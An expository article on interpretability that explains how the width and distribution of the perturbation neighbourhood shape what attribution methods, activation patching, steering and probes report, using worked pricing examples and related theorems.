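# How the choice of perturbation neighbourhood shapes what interpretability methods report

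## What attribution methods, patching and probes do, and what a neighbourhood is

Interpretability is the study of what a trained machine-learning model has learned and why it behaves as it does. In many interpretability methods, a researcher picks a case, alters something about it, runs the model again and records how the output changes, then summarises the results as an explanation. The researcher can alter the input, for instance by deleting a word from a sentence, or alter an activation, which is the vector of numbers that a neural network computes at one of its layers. The choice of which alterations to try and how large to make them can affect the explanation even when the model stays the same.

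### From one prediction to an attribution

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a hypothetical model that predicts flu from a patient's symptoms. A short list explains the prediction, with sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Such a list is an attribution, which scores each input feature by how much it contributed to the output.

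Some invented numbers, which ignore fatigue, show where the scores could come from. Say the model gives a flu probability of 0.9 to a patient with both sneezing and headache, 0.5 with sneezing alone, 0.3 with headache alone and 0.1 with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, switching off sneezing lowers the output by 0.6, and switching off headache lowers it by 0.4. Those scores add up to 1.0, but switching off both symptoms lowers the output by only 0.8. The sum is too large because the symptoms interact. Sneezing adds 0.6 if the patient has a headache and 0.4 otherwise. Its contribution therefore isn't a single number, and attribution methods differ in how they combine the possible values.

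LIME, which Ribeiro and his co-authors proposed, replaces the complicated model with a simple one that holds only near the case at hand. It creates altered copies of the case by switching off random selections of features and obtains the model's output for each copy. It then fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. (The version for tables of numbers first sorts each feature into ranges.) The formula is the surrogate, and its coefficients are the attribution. The weight in the original paper is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between copy and original and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. In the flu example, only four copies are possible. If all four have equal weight, the least-squares fit gives sneezing 0.5 and headache 0.3. If σ is so small that the copy with neither symptom has almost no weight relative to the others,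 the coefficients move to 0.6 and 0.4.

Methods based on Shapley values divide the model's output among the features, using a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. For each feature, the rule measures how much the output changes when the feature joins a subset of the others, and averages that change over all the subsets. Sneezing adds 0.4 to the empty subset and 0.6 to the subset containing headache, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The same calculation gives headache 0.3, and the two now add up to 0.8 as they should. With more features, the subsets carry unequal weights. A subset of size s, out of n features, has weight s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, which is equivalent to averaging over every order in which the features could join. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature and passes a million at twenty, so practical methods use a sample or an approximation.

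SHAP is the best-known method of this family. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) define its scores to add up to the difference between the model's prediction for a given case and its average prediction, called the base value. Computing the scores requires treating some features as missing, but most models cannot run with a gap in the input, and some features, such as a home's floor area, have no value that means "absent". SHAP therefore averages the model's output over replacement values for the missing features, drawn from a reference distribution. In the definition, this is the distribution of the missing features given the values of the remaining ones. To make the computation easier, Lundberg and Lee allow the assumption that features are independent, in which case the replacement values do not depend on the remaining features.

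The gradient of an output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes per tiny change in each feature, and computing it does not visibly alter the input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applies this to image classifiers. A single backward pass through the network gives a derivative for each pixel, and an image of these derivatives is called a saliency map. A gradient can miss a feature that matters. Suppose the flu model's output rises with body temperature up to 39 °C and is flat above that. For a patient at 40 °C, the gradient for temperature is zero, although the fever may be the main reason for the prediction.

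Gradients can also fluctuate sharply between inputs that look identical to a person. To address this, *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) makes n copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, computes a saliency map for each copy and averages the maps. The average describes how the model responds in a region around the image, whereas the plain gradient describes its response at one point.

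Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that methods of this kind indicate which inputs matter for a prediction, but not how the model processes them. To learn that, researchers examine the network's internals.

### Working on activations

Activation patching applies the same experiment to a model's internal parts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find where the model handles the landmark, a researcher first runs it on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one activation, such as the output of a single layer, with the saved Louvre value, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. If the score for "Paris" rises and the score for "Rome" falls,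 the overwritten activation carried information about which landmark it was. The difference in output before and after the patch is the attribution for that component, and repeating the procedure for each layer gives a map of attributions across layers.

The choice of replacement determines what the map shows. The original activation reflects many facts about the prompt, including that it is in English, concerns the Colosseum, and states a location. A replacement from the Louvre prompt changes the landmark and keeps the rest roughly constant. If the replacement comes from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, the same procedure finds where the model stores the language. Other researchers overwrite the activation with zeros or with its mean over a dataset, which can disturb all of these facts together.

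In steering, the researcher adds a vector to an activation rather than replacing the activation. The usual formula is h + αv, where h is the activation, v is the chosen vector and α is the strength. The vector is often a difference between two averages. To get one that controls refusal, for example, a researcher averages the activations on prompts that the model refuses and subtracts the average on matched prompts that it answers. Adding a positive multiple of this vector should push the model towards refusing, and a negative multiple should push it towards complying. How far the activation moves depends on the length of v as well as on α. *Steering Awareness* (2025), for example, uses vectors at whatever length the subtraction produces, so the same α moves the activation twice as far for a concept whose vector is twice as long.

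A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict some property from a model's activations, without changing the model or its inputs. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. A researcher records the model's activations on sentences whose words are labelled by part of speech, then trains a classifier to predict those labels from the activations alone. If the classifier does well on sentences held back from training, the activations contain information about parts of speech, but the probe cannot show whether the sentiment model uses it. Belinkov also notes that a probe's accuracy depends on the dataset used for probing as well as on the model, which is why probes belong in the same discussion as methods that make changes.

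### Width and distribution

A neighbourhood is the set of changed inputs or activations that a method samples around the case it explains, each with a probability or weight. Its width is a number that sets how far from that case the samples reach, or how far away they can be and still count. Its distribution determines which kinds of change occur and how often. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight attribution methods, including LIME and SmoothGrad, share one mathematical form and differ only in the neighbourhood and the measure of error they use.

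A sketch with two features shows both parts. The horizontal axis is a home's floor area, and the vertical axis is its number of rooms. Each real home is a dot. Larger homes tend to have more rooms, so the dots form a band from the lower left to the upper right. A cross on the band marks the home whose predicted price needs explaining. The neighbourhood is a cloud of new dots around the cross, one for each altered home that the method feeds to the model.

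The width of the cloud affects the slope of the line fitted to it. Suppose the predicted price depends only on floor area, rising by €5,000 per square metre up to 100 square metres and by €2,000 per square metre beyond that, and that the home at the cross measures 90 square metres. If the cloud spans 85 to 95 square metres, a line fitted to the predictions has a slope of €5,000 per square metre. If it is spread evenly from 40 to 140, the least-squares slope drops to about €3,900, because the line is now fitted to both stretches. No part of the model has that slope, which is a correct average over a region chosen by whoever ran the method.

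To see the effect of distribution, we can keep the cloud the same size and change its shape. Altering area and rooms independently produces a round cloud, while altering them together, as they vary in real homes, produces a cigar-shaped cloud along the band. Suppose the predicted price rises sharply with each extra room, but only for homes with many small rooms, a kind that no one has ever built. The cigar-shaped cloud never reaches that corner of the square, so the fitted score for rooms is zero. A round cloud wide enough to reach the corner gives rooms a positive score. Neither score is a mistake, because the model responds to the number of rooms only in that corner.

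Width and distribution take different forms across methods, and the notation varies too. Ribeiro and his co-authors write LIME's width as σ, while Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) write it as ν and call it the bandwidth in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. In SmoothGrad, σ is the size of the noise itself.

| Method | Width | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | kernel width, ν | random sets of switched-off features and the values that stand in for them |
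| SHAP | no adjustable width; the Shapley formula fixes the weights | subsets of the features, with replacements from the reference distribution |
| Gradient | vanishingly small | a tiny change to each feature |
| SmoothGrad | noise level, σ | Gaussian noise, independent for each pixel |
| Activation patching | distance between the original activation and its replacement | the source prompts, or zeros, or a dataset mean |
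| Steering | α times the length of v | the single direction v |
| Probe | how varied the probing dataset is | the probing dataset |

The last row uses the term "neighbourhood" loosely, because a probe is not centred on a case being explained. The dataset still plays the same role by determining the region of activations to which the result applies.

### Leaving the data manifold

The band of dots in the sketch is a simple data manifold, the region where real inputs lie. A point elsewhere in the square is off-manifold. Changing the features independently moves points off the band, because the band exists only because the two features vary together. If a one-room studio flat and a nine-room villa swap room counts, each number is still ordinary, but the nine-room studio lies in the empty upper left of the square and the one-room villa in the empty lower right. *Unrestricted Permutation forces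 Extrapolation* (2019) describes the same effect for a method that shuffles one column of a dataset to measure how much a model relies on it. When two features are correlated, the real points lie near the diagonal, while the shuffled points fill the whole square.

SHAP can create off-manifold inputs when it draws replacements as though features were independent. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) calls this splicing, since each test input combines parts of two real ones, and notes that it would be justified only if all the features were independent. Training included no examples off the manifold, so the model's outputs there are extrapolations, and a score built on them may describe how the model extrapolates more than how it treats real cases. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes three further ways to limit this problem.

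Activations have a manifold too, the set of vectors a network produces when it runs on real inputs without interference. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use a disc to show how patching can produce activations outside this manifold. Suppose the natural activations have two coordinates and fill a disc of radius r around the origin. A patch that combines the first coordinate of the activation at (r, 0) with the second coordinate of the one at (0, r) produces (r, r). This point is r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther out than the edge of the disc. They extend the argument to every shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes, because the coordinates in such a box can vary independently. Divergence is the distance between altered and natural activations. Some divergence is harmless, for instance when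 it lies along directions that have no effect on later layers.

These methods need both a model and a neighbourhood to produce any number, so a result cannot be attributed to only one of them. A reader can still test whether a conclusion depends on the neighbourhood's width or distribution by keeping the model fixed and switching to another neighbourhood that would have suited the stated claim equally well. If the conclusion changes, the claim was partly about the neighbourhood. For example, "€3,900 per square metre" is true of the pricing model over homes from 40 to 140 square metres, but it is wrong by €1,100 as an estimate of what one more square metre would add to a home of 90.

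## Stating which neighbourhood the claim is about

A score such as the pricing model's €3,900 per square metre is incomplete until the researcher states which homes it covers. Han and colleagues found that eight attribution methods share one formula, which makes the dependence on the choice of neighbourhood explicit. A researcher can use the formula to trace a disagreement between two methods to what each one sampled or to how each one scored the fit.

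### One formula for eight methods

Let f be the complex model and x₀ the case to explain. A random change ξ from a distribution Z turns x₀ into an altered copy, x₀ ⊕ ξ, where ⊕ stands for whichever operation combines the two, usually addition or multiplication. The surrogate g comes from a class G of simple models, and a loss ℓ measures how badly g matches f on each copy. The explanation is the surrogate with the lowest expected loss:

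g* = arg min_{g ∈ G} E_{ξ∼Z} [ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ]

Z represents the neighbourhood mathematically. Han and colleagues require a loss to have an expected value of zero exactly when f and g agree on every copy Z can produce. Squared error, which compares the outputs of f and g, meets this condition. Gradient matching, which compares their gradients, meets it up to a constant, since adding a constant to a function leaves its gradient unchanged.

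SmoothGrad is a case of this formula even though it never fits a surrogate and only averages the gradients of f over noisy copies of the input. A linear surrogate has the same gradient w everywhere, so minimising the gradient-matching loss means finding the w with the smallest average squared distance from the gradients of f at those copies. That w is the mean of those gradients, which is the SmoothGrad score.

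Among the methods in the table, Occlusion switches off one feature at a time and records the drop in output. Gradient × Input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. Integrated Gradients does the same with the average derivative along a straight line from a baseline input (here all zeros) to x₀. KernelSHAP computes SHAP scores with a weighted regression, and C-LIME is a version of LIME for continuous features.

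| Method | Neighbourhood around x₀ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | x₀ + ξ, Gaussian noise with σ shrinking to 0 | gradient matching |
| SmoothGrad | x₀ + ξ, Gaussian noise | gradient matching |
| C-LIME | x₀ + ξ, Gaussian noise | squared error |
| Integrated Gradients | ξx₀, with ξ a single number spread evenly from 0 to 1 | gradient matching |
| Gradient × Input | ξx₀, with ξ spread evenly from a to 1, and a approaching 1 | gradient matching |
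| LIME | features on or off at random, exponential kernel | squared error |
| KernelSHAP | features on or off at random, Shapley kernel | squared error |
| Occlusion | one feature at a time | squared error |

LIME and KernelSHAP differ only in how they weight the perturbed copies of x₀. LIME's kernel gives more weight to copies that keep most of the features. The Shapley kernel gives the same weight to a copy that keeps only one feature as to a copy that loses only one, so a SHAP score depends as much on the model's behaviour far from x₀ as on its behaviour close to it.

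Some apparent disagreements are only differences in units. If a model is linear with weights w, methods that add noise to the input x₀ return w, while those that multiply the input by noise return w times x₀. Han and colleagues confirmed this on a linear regression that predicts life expectancy. For a house-price model that adds €5,000 per square metre everywhere, SmoothGrad gives floor area a score of 5,000, the price of one more square metre. For a home of 90 square metres, Occlusion gives it a score of 450,000, the price of having 90 square metres rather than none.

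The framework covers attribution to input features. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that attribution to a network's internal components relies on the same techniques, and they class forms of activation patching with Occlusion as direct perturbation. They do not extend the proofs to patching, but anyone who uses patching also has to choose and report a distribution of replacements.

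### Why SmoothGrad and continuous LIME agree

SmoothGrad and C-LIME use the same neighbourhood but different losses. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that the two methods still have the same expected result. Their C-LIME draws perturbed copies of x₀ from a Gaussian distribution around it and fits an ordinary least-squares surrogate, without LIME's distance weights, sorting of features into ranges or penalty on complicated surrogates.

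For a copy a from a Gaussian with mean x₀ and covariance Σ, both methods converge to

Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a))

For C-LIME, this is the standard formula for a regression slope, the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input. For SmoothGrad, it follows from Stein's lemma, which gives cov(a, f(a)) = Σ E[∇f(a)] when a is Gaussian with covariance Σ. Multiplying both sides by Σ⁻¹ leaves the average gradient on the right.

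If we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 square metres to the size of the 90-square-metre home, about 84% of the noisy copies fall below 100 square metres, where the gradient is €5,000 per square metre. The rest fall where it is €2,000, so the average gradient is about €4,520. A least-squares line fitted to the copies' predicted prices has the same slope, although fitting it doesn't require computing any gradients.

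The agreement between the average gradient and the least-squares slope depends on the noise being Gaussian. With homes spread evenly from 40 to 140 square metres, the average gradient is €3,800 but the least-squares slope is about €3,900. The proof also doesn't cover LIME as most people run it, with ranges, weights and a penalty.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues also proved that no explanation of a complicated model fits well in every neighbourhood. The proof starts from a measure of how poorly the simple models can imitate f:

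d(f, G) = min over g in G of the largest loss between f and g anywhere in the input space

Even the best simple model in G must make an error as large as d(f, G) somewhere when it approximates f. By the theorem, if an explanation g* has an error of at most ε throughout a neighbourhood Z₁, then there is another neighbourhood Z₂ of the same case in which the largest error of g* is at least d(f, G).

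Z₂ consists of samples spread evenly along the straight line from x₀ to the point in the input space where g* fits worst. The largest error of g* on this line is therefore its largest error anywhere. That error is at least d(f, G), the lowest worst-case error that any model in G achieves.

In the pricing example, suppose floor area ranges from 40 to 140 square metres and the loss is the absolute error. The best straight line over the whole range is wrong by €36,000 at its worst points, so d(f, G) is €36,000. The line fitted between 85 and 95 square metres has no error there. Z₂ is the range from 90 to 140 square metres, and at 140 the same line overprices the home by €120,000.

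The proof assumes nothing about the type of model, input or output, but the conclusion is weaker than the name suggests. If f is a simple model, d(f, G) is zero and one explanation can fit everywhere. The bound applies to the largest error in Z₂, so the average error may still be small. Z₂ may also include inputs that no user cares about, such as those off the data manifold. The theorem does rule out a best explanation of a complicated model that is independent of the neighbourhood.

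Two explanations can therefore disagree and both be right. The table gives the root-mean-square error of two least-squares lines over two ranges of floor area.

| Line | Error over 85–95 m² | Error over 40–140 m² |
|---|---|---|
| €5,000 per m², fitted to 85–95 m² | €0 | €43,800 |
| €3,900 per m², fitted to 40–140 m² | €24,200 | €20,400 |

Each line is the better summary of the range it was fitted on, so we can't say which slope is correct until we specify which homes it should describe.

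The choice of neighbourhood also affects tests of explanations. Han and colleagues used several methods to explain 100 of a neural network's life-expectancy predictions, then altered the features that each method had ranked least important. If a ranking is good, altering these features should barely change the prediction. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. They saw the same pattern with other models and with data on home-equity credit. A benchmark that uses only one of these alterations therefore favours one group of methods.

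This experiment is more useful as a warning about benchmarks than as a test of the theorem. Setting a feature to zero changes a linear model's output by the weight times the feature's value, while adding noise changes it in proportion to the weight alone. Each group of methods would therefore score best on its own test even with a linear model, where the theorem does not apply.

### Three sources of a reported score

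A reported score can mix the behaviour that the claim is about with two kinds of artefact. Let Q be the neighbourhood that the claim concerns and P the one that the researcher sampled. Let A(Z) be the exact score on a neighbourhood Z, with unlimited samples and no bins or penalties. Then

reported score = A(Q) + [A(P) − A(Q)] + [reported score − A(P)]

A(Q) is the model's behaviour where the claim applies, so it is a finding, not an artefact. A(P) − A(Q) is a mismatch because it reflects real behaviour of the model in some other neighbourhood. The last bracket is estimation error, which includes noise from limited samples and the effects of sorting features into bins and of penalties that push small coefficients to zero.

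Suppose a researcher estimates that one more square metre adds €4,300 to the value of the 90-square-metre home, when the true figure is €5,000. If the samples were spread evenly from 40 to 140 square metres, the exact slope over that range is about €3,900, so the mismatch contributes −€1,100 and estimation error contributes +€400. Taking more samples would reduce the estimation error and move the estimate towards €3,900, farther from the true figure. Close agreement between repeated runs is therefore no evidence that the researcher sampled the right neighbourhood.

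Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME on artificial data where all three sources appear. A decision tree split the cases into six groups, and within each group three of eight features determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data, ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group and recorded the three features that each run selected. For one of these cases, the results support three different claims:

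- "Features 5, 6 and 7 matter near this case" describes the model's behaviour in the neighbourhood of interest. LIME picked up these features when the researchers cut its sampling distance to a tenth of the default.
- "The features that split the groups matter near this case" is a mismatch. LIME favoured those features at its default distance, where the samples reached into other groups. They do matter over that wider region.
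- "These three features matter and the other five do not", if it rests on a single run, may be estimation error, because repeated runs on the same case could select different features.

The known rules describe the data, and the forest may not have learned them all. Where the shorter distance recovered the local features, the forest must have learned something about them, so the default distance is the more likely reason LIME missed them. For the groups where no shorter distance was tried, a poorly trained forest is still a possible explanation.

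Methods that share a target can also give different results because of estimation error. SmoothGrad and C-LIME agree in expectation, but Agarwal and colleagues derive different bounds on the number of samples they need. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of features for SmoothGrad and faster than linearly for C-LIME. In their experiments, both methods needed far fewer samples than the bounds, and SmoothGrad converged sooner. According to *The Query Channel* (2026), a simple and valid explanation may exist but be impossible to recover from the queries when a method masks features at random, as LIME and KernelSHAP do.

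Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey that every attribution method makes assumptions, and recommend that studies report theirs, including the perturbation distribution P. To detect a mismatch, a reader also needs Q, which depends on the question and not on the software. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, treat an explanation as a statistic, a summary computed from a function, a distribution and a case. They argue that it has an interpretation only if its link to some intuitive question is clear. In their view, "Which features are important?" does not meet that standard, because methods that all claim to answer it give very different results.

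### What a single local explanation can establish

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider users who want to know how a model's output changes when one feature moves within a distance δ of its current value. A loan applicant, for example, might ask whether a higher income would help. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, it scores each feature as if that feature's function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

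The theorem treats the user's inference as a hypothesis test between two behaviours, such as rising and falling. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it, and each takes its lowest value over all models with the relevant behaviour. For any test that uses only the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves equality, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing.

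To see why, suppose floor area is a model's only feature. Completeness then requires floor area's score to equal the prediction minus the average prediction. If two models both value the home at €450,000 and average €400,000 over the reference homes, floor area scores €50,000 in each, even if the predicted price rises with floor area around 90 square metres in one model and falls in the other. The general proof keeps the model's behaviour fixed within δ of the input and changes it elsewhere until the score reaches any chosen value. It requires a reference distribution with some probability outside the interval and a class of models rich enough to contain the changed versions. Neural networks of reasonable size usually satisfy the second condition.

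This is a clear mismatch between neighbourhoods, because the claim concerns a small interval and the score depends on cases outside it. The result is also more specific than the no-free-lunch theorem, which guarantees a failure somewhere but not necessarily in the region of interest. Sarpong and Commey summarise this result too broadly, as ruling out any attribution method with a small set of reasonable properties. It concerns complete and linear methods and the worst case over many models, so a particular SHAP score may still indicate the right direction.

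Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They then compared attributions with the effect of moving a feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

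The theorem does not apply to the gradient because the gradient is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient can be used to tell whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided the change in the feature is small enough. How small the change must be depends on how sharply the model curves near the case, which the gradient alone does not show.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, build a definition around this gap. The reader begins with a class of functions that might be the model. Learning the prediction at x₀ narrows the class to F_predict, the functions that give the same prediction. Learning the explanation narrows it again to F_explain, the functions that also have the same explanation. The explanation is informative if

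Rₙ(F_explain) < Rₙ(F_predict)

Here Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. It is the quality of the best match that any function in the class achieves on n random inputs with random labels of +1 or −1, averaged over many draws. An explanation is uninformative if it excludes some functions but leaves the class just as able to fit random labels.

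A gradient fails this test if the reader knows only that the model is differentiable and bounded. The n inputs almost certainly do not include x₀, so some tiny region around x₀ contains none of them. Inside that region, we can bend the function in F_predict that best fits the random labels until its gradient at x₀ matches the explanation. The altered function belongs to F_explain and fits the labels as well as before, so the complexity has not fallen. For example, a ripple that moves the predicted price by at most €1 but repeats every 0.001 square metres has slopes of up to about €6,300 per square metre, so a gradient taken on it would be correct but useless for pricing an extension.

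One remedy is to know more about the model. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative if their length is at most α and they differ between any two points by at most β times the distance between those points. The limit on length is not enough by itself. With the limit on change, the gradient's prediction at distance r from x₀ is off by at most βr²/2. If β is 20, a gradient of €5,000 per square metre at 90 square metres predicts the price change for a home 10 square metres larger to within €1,000. But the pricing model is piecewise linear, as are many neural networks. Their gradients jump at each kink, so no finite β holds across the whole input space.

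The other remedy is to state a region of validity. The developer reports the gradient with a radius r and a constant, and guarantees that between any two points inside the radius, the gradient changes by no more than the constant times the distance between them. For the pricing model, the developer could state that the gradient is €5,000 per square metre at 90 square metres and stays the same for 9 square metres on either side. This makes the gradient informative even if the reader otherwise knows only that the model's gradients are bounded. The developer still has to justify the guarantee, because gradients calculated at a handful of points could miss a narrow ripple between those points.

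SHAP follows the same pattern, though it samples far more widely. Its scores are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but become informative, with enough test points, when depth is limited. However, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features cannot represent even some extremely simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

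Günther and colleagues doubt that current local methods are suitable for explanations under the European Union's AI Act. Their theorems support asking for a stated region more strongly than giving up local explanations. The definition shows whether the class of candidates became simpler, but not by how much, and they leave open which values of β would make a gradient useful in practice. They also acknowledge the objection that a person may want only the reasons for one decision, not a reconstruction of the model. They answer that the methods themselves probe the model away from x₀, so an explanation necessarily has implications for other inputs.

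Local explanations work well when they answer a specific question about a specific region. Bordt and colleagues give counterfactual explanations and anchors as examples. A counterfactual explanation presents a change that would alter the decision, and an anchor is a rule that outlines a region where most cases get the same decision. Günther and colleagues prove that an anchor is informative even for trees of unlimited depth if every case it covers gets the same decision. A counterfactual is informative for similarly broad classes of models if it is the nearest possible one, but common software does not guarantee finding the nearest.

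A user with access to the model can also query it directly in the region of interest. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a test that samples n values of a feature within δ and reports an effect if any of them changes the output. If the output changes by at most L per unit of the feature, and an effect of size ε is worth detecting, the test never raises a false alarm and has sensitivity

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

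With L = 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% effect on the output, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that can change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features require roughly 20,000.

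## Choosing the width of the neighbourhood

LIME and similar methods fit a straight line to a model's outputs near one case, giving nearby samples more weight. Statisticians call this local regression, and they have studied for decades how the width of the neighbourhood affects the slope. Their theory explains much of what happens to an attribution when the width changes. The theory doesn't fit perfectly, because they developed it for noisy data that someone else had collected, whereas interpretability researchers can query a model anywhere and usually get an exact output.

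### Local regression

William Cleveland popularised the method in 1979 as a way to draw a smooth curve through a scatterplot. To estimate the curve at a point x, we fit a line to the data around x and let distant points count for less. Chang and Braun (2026), in *Bias Reduction for Local Polynomial Derivative Estimation*, set this out as a weighted least-squares problem. Up to a constant factor, it is to find the height a and slope b that minimise

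Σᵢ [yᵢ − a − b(xᵢ − x)]² K((xᵢ − x)/h)

Each yᵢ is the value of the true curve at xᵢ plus random noise. The kernel K is a weight that falls with distance, and h is the width. LIME solves the same problem with a model's outputs as the yᵢ, although it usually adds a penalty on large coefficients.

The slope b estimates the curve's derivative at x with two kinds of error, bias and variance. The bias arises because the curve isn't straight within the neighbourhood, and for a smooth curve it grows in proportion to h². The variance comes from noise that differs from one dataset to the next, and is roughly the noise variance divided by the number of points and by the square of their spread. With n evenly scattered points, about nh of them fall inside the neighbourhood and their spread is about h, so the variance of the slope is proportional to 1/(nh³). Chang and Braun take this rate from a 1996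 textbook by Jianqing Fan and Irène Gijbels.

David Ruppert and Matt Wand extended the theory to several features in 1994. With d features, the neighbourhood holds about nh^d points, so by the same argument the variance is proportional to 1/(nh^(d+2)). Halving the width cuts the bias to a quarter whatever the number of features, but it multiplies the variance by 8 with one feature and by 4,096 with ten. The width that minimises the mean squared error is proportional to n^(−1/(d+6)), so a thousand times as many points would narrow it by a factor of 2.7 with one feature and only 1.5 with ten.

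Chang and Braun's simulations show the trade-off. In one, they estimated the slope of sin(2πx), which ranges from −6.3 to 6.3, from 601 points with a noise standard deviation of 0.3. At the best width, 0.063, the estimate had an average bias of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.28. They then applied a correction that estimates how much the smoothing has flattened the curve and adds it back. One round nearly halved the mean squared error and raised the best width to 0.092. On real measurements of head acceleration in simulated motorcycle crashes, one round changed the steepest estimated fall from −7.4 to −11.1 at the same width, but also more than doubled the roughness of the estimated curve.

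### The slope as an average gradient

If the samples come from a Gaussian distribution centred on x, the slope of the best line has a simple meaning at every width. Write each sample as x + u, where u has mean zero and standard deviation h. The least-squares slope is E[u f(x + u)]/h². The Gaussian density p satisfies p′(u) = −u p(u)/h², so we can replace u p(u) by −h² p′(u) and integrate by parts:

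E[u f(x + u)] = −h² ∫ f(x + u) p′(u) du = h² ∫ f′(x + u) p(u) du

Dividing by h² leaves E[f′(x + u)], the average gradient over the neighbourhood. With several independent features, the same step works for each one. (This is the one-dimensional proof of Stein's lemma, which explained why SmoothGrad and C-LIME agree.) Chang and Braun's expansion for a Gaussian kernel gives the same average as a series:

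slope = f′(x) + (h²/2) f‴(x) + (h⁴/8) f⁽⁵⁾(x) + …

The second derivative is absent because a symmetric neighbourhood cancels it. The leading error therefore depends on how fast the curvature changes.

Take f(x) = x − 0.3 sin(10x), a steady rise of 1 per unit with a ripple that repeats every 0.63. Its gradient is 1 − 3cos(10x), which is −2 at x = 0. Averaging the gradient over a Gaussian neighbourhood of zero gives

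slope = 1 − 3 exp(−50h²)

The table also gives R², the share of the variation in f within the neighbourhood that the line accounts for.

| Width h | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | −0.82 | 0.54 |
| 0.148 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

At a width of 0.01, the slope describes changes much smaller than the ripple, and it correctly shows that a tiny increase in x lowers the output. At widths of 0.5 and above, it describes the trend and correctly shows that a large increase raises the output. Slopes at widths in between mix the two effects. The function falls between about −0.12 and 0.12, and the nearest other falls begin about 0.5 from zero. At h = 0.1, 78% of the samples lie in the central falling stretch, so the average slope is negative, but it is less than half as steep as the tangent. At h = 0.2, only 46% of the samples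 lie there, and the steep rises on either side outweigh the fall. The slope of zero at h = 0.148 is the easiest to misread, because it suggests that x has no effect when the falls and rises actually cancel.

The h² rule for bias is accurate only for narrow neighbourhoods. It gives a slope of −0.5 at h = 0.1, where the correct value is −0.82, and a slope of 4 at h = 0.2, where the correct value is 0.59.

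A statistician who wants the derivative at zero would call any estimate other than −2 biased. If the question is about changes of one or two units, the answer is 1 and the tangent's slope is wrong. Bias correction like Chang and Braun's always moves the estimate towards the tangent's slope, so it improves an estimate of the derivative but makes the answer worse for these larger changes.

### Exact outputs and noisy ones

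The classical warning against small widths assumes noisy outputs, but a deterministic model always returns the same output for the same input, as Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) point out in *OptiLIME*. The only scatter around the fitted line comes from the model's curvature, and for a smooth model that scatter shrinks with the neighbourhood. A calculation gives the order of the slope's variance in four situations, assuming that many samples fall inside the neighbourhood and that the model has ordinary curvature at the case being explained.

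| How the method samples | Noisy outputs | Exact outputs |
|---|---|---|
| draws all n samples at width h | 1/(nh²) | h²/n |
| draws widely, then down-weights | 1/(nh^(d+2)) | h^(2−d)/n |

A smaller width makes the slope more stable if the outputs are exact and the method samples close to the case. If the method samples widely and the model has more than two features, a small width makes the slope unstable because too few samples land close to the case.

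Noise also returns when the output is itself random, as when a language model samples its answer. Suppose the sine function's outputs have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a researcher draws 100 local samples. At h = 0.01, the standard error of the slope is about 1, half the slope's value. At h = 0.1, the noise contributes only 0.1 to the standard error.

Hard labels cause a different problem. Suppose a model labels a home "large" if it exceeds 100 square metres and reveals only the label. For a home of 90 square metres, the slope at h = 2 is practically zero, because no perturbed copy is likely to cross the threshold. The slope is 0.024 per square metre at h = 10 and 0.008 at h = 50. For a home exactly at the threshold, both the slope and its sampling error grow as 1/h, so the slope does not converge as the neighbourhood narrows.

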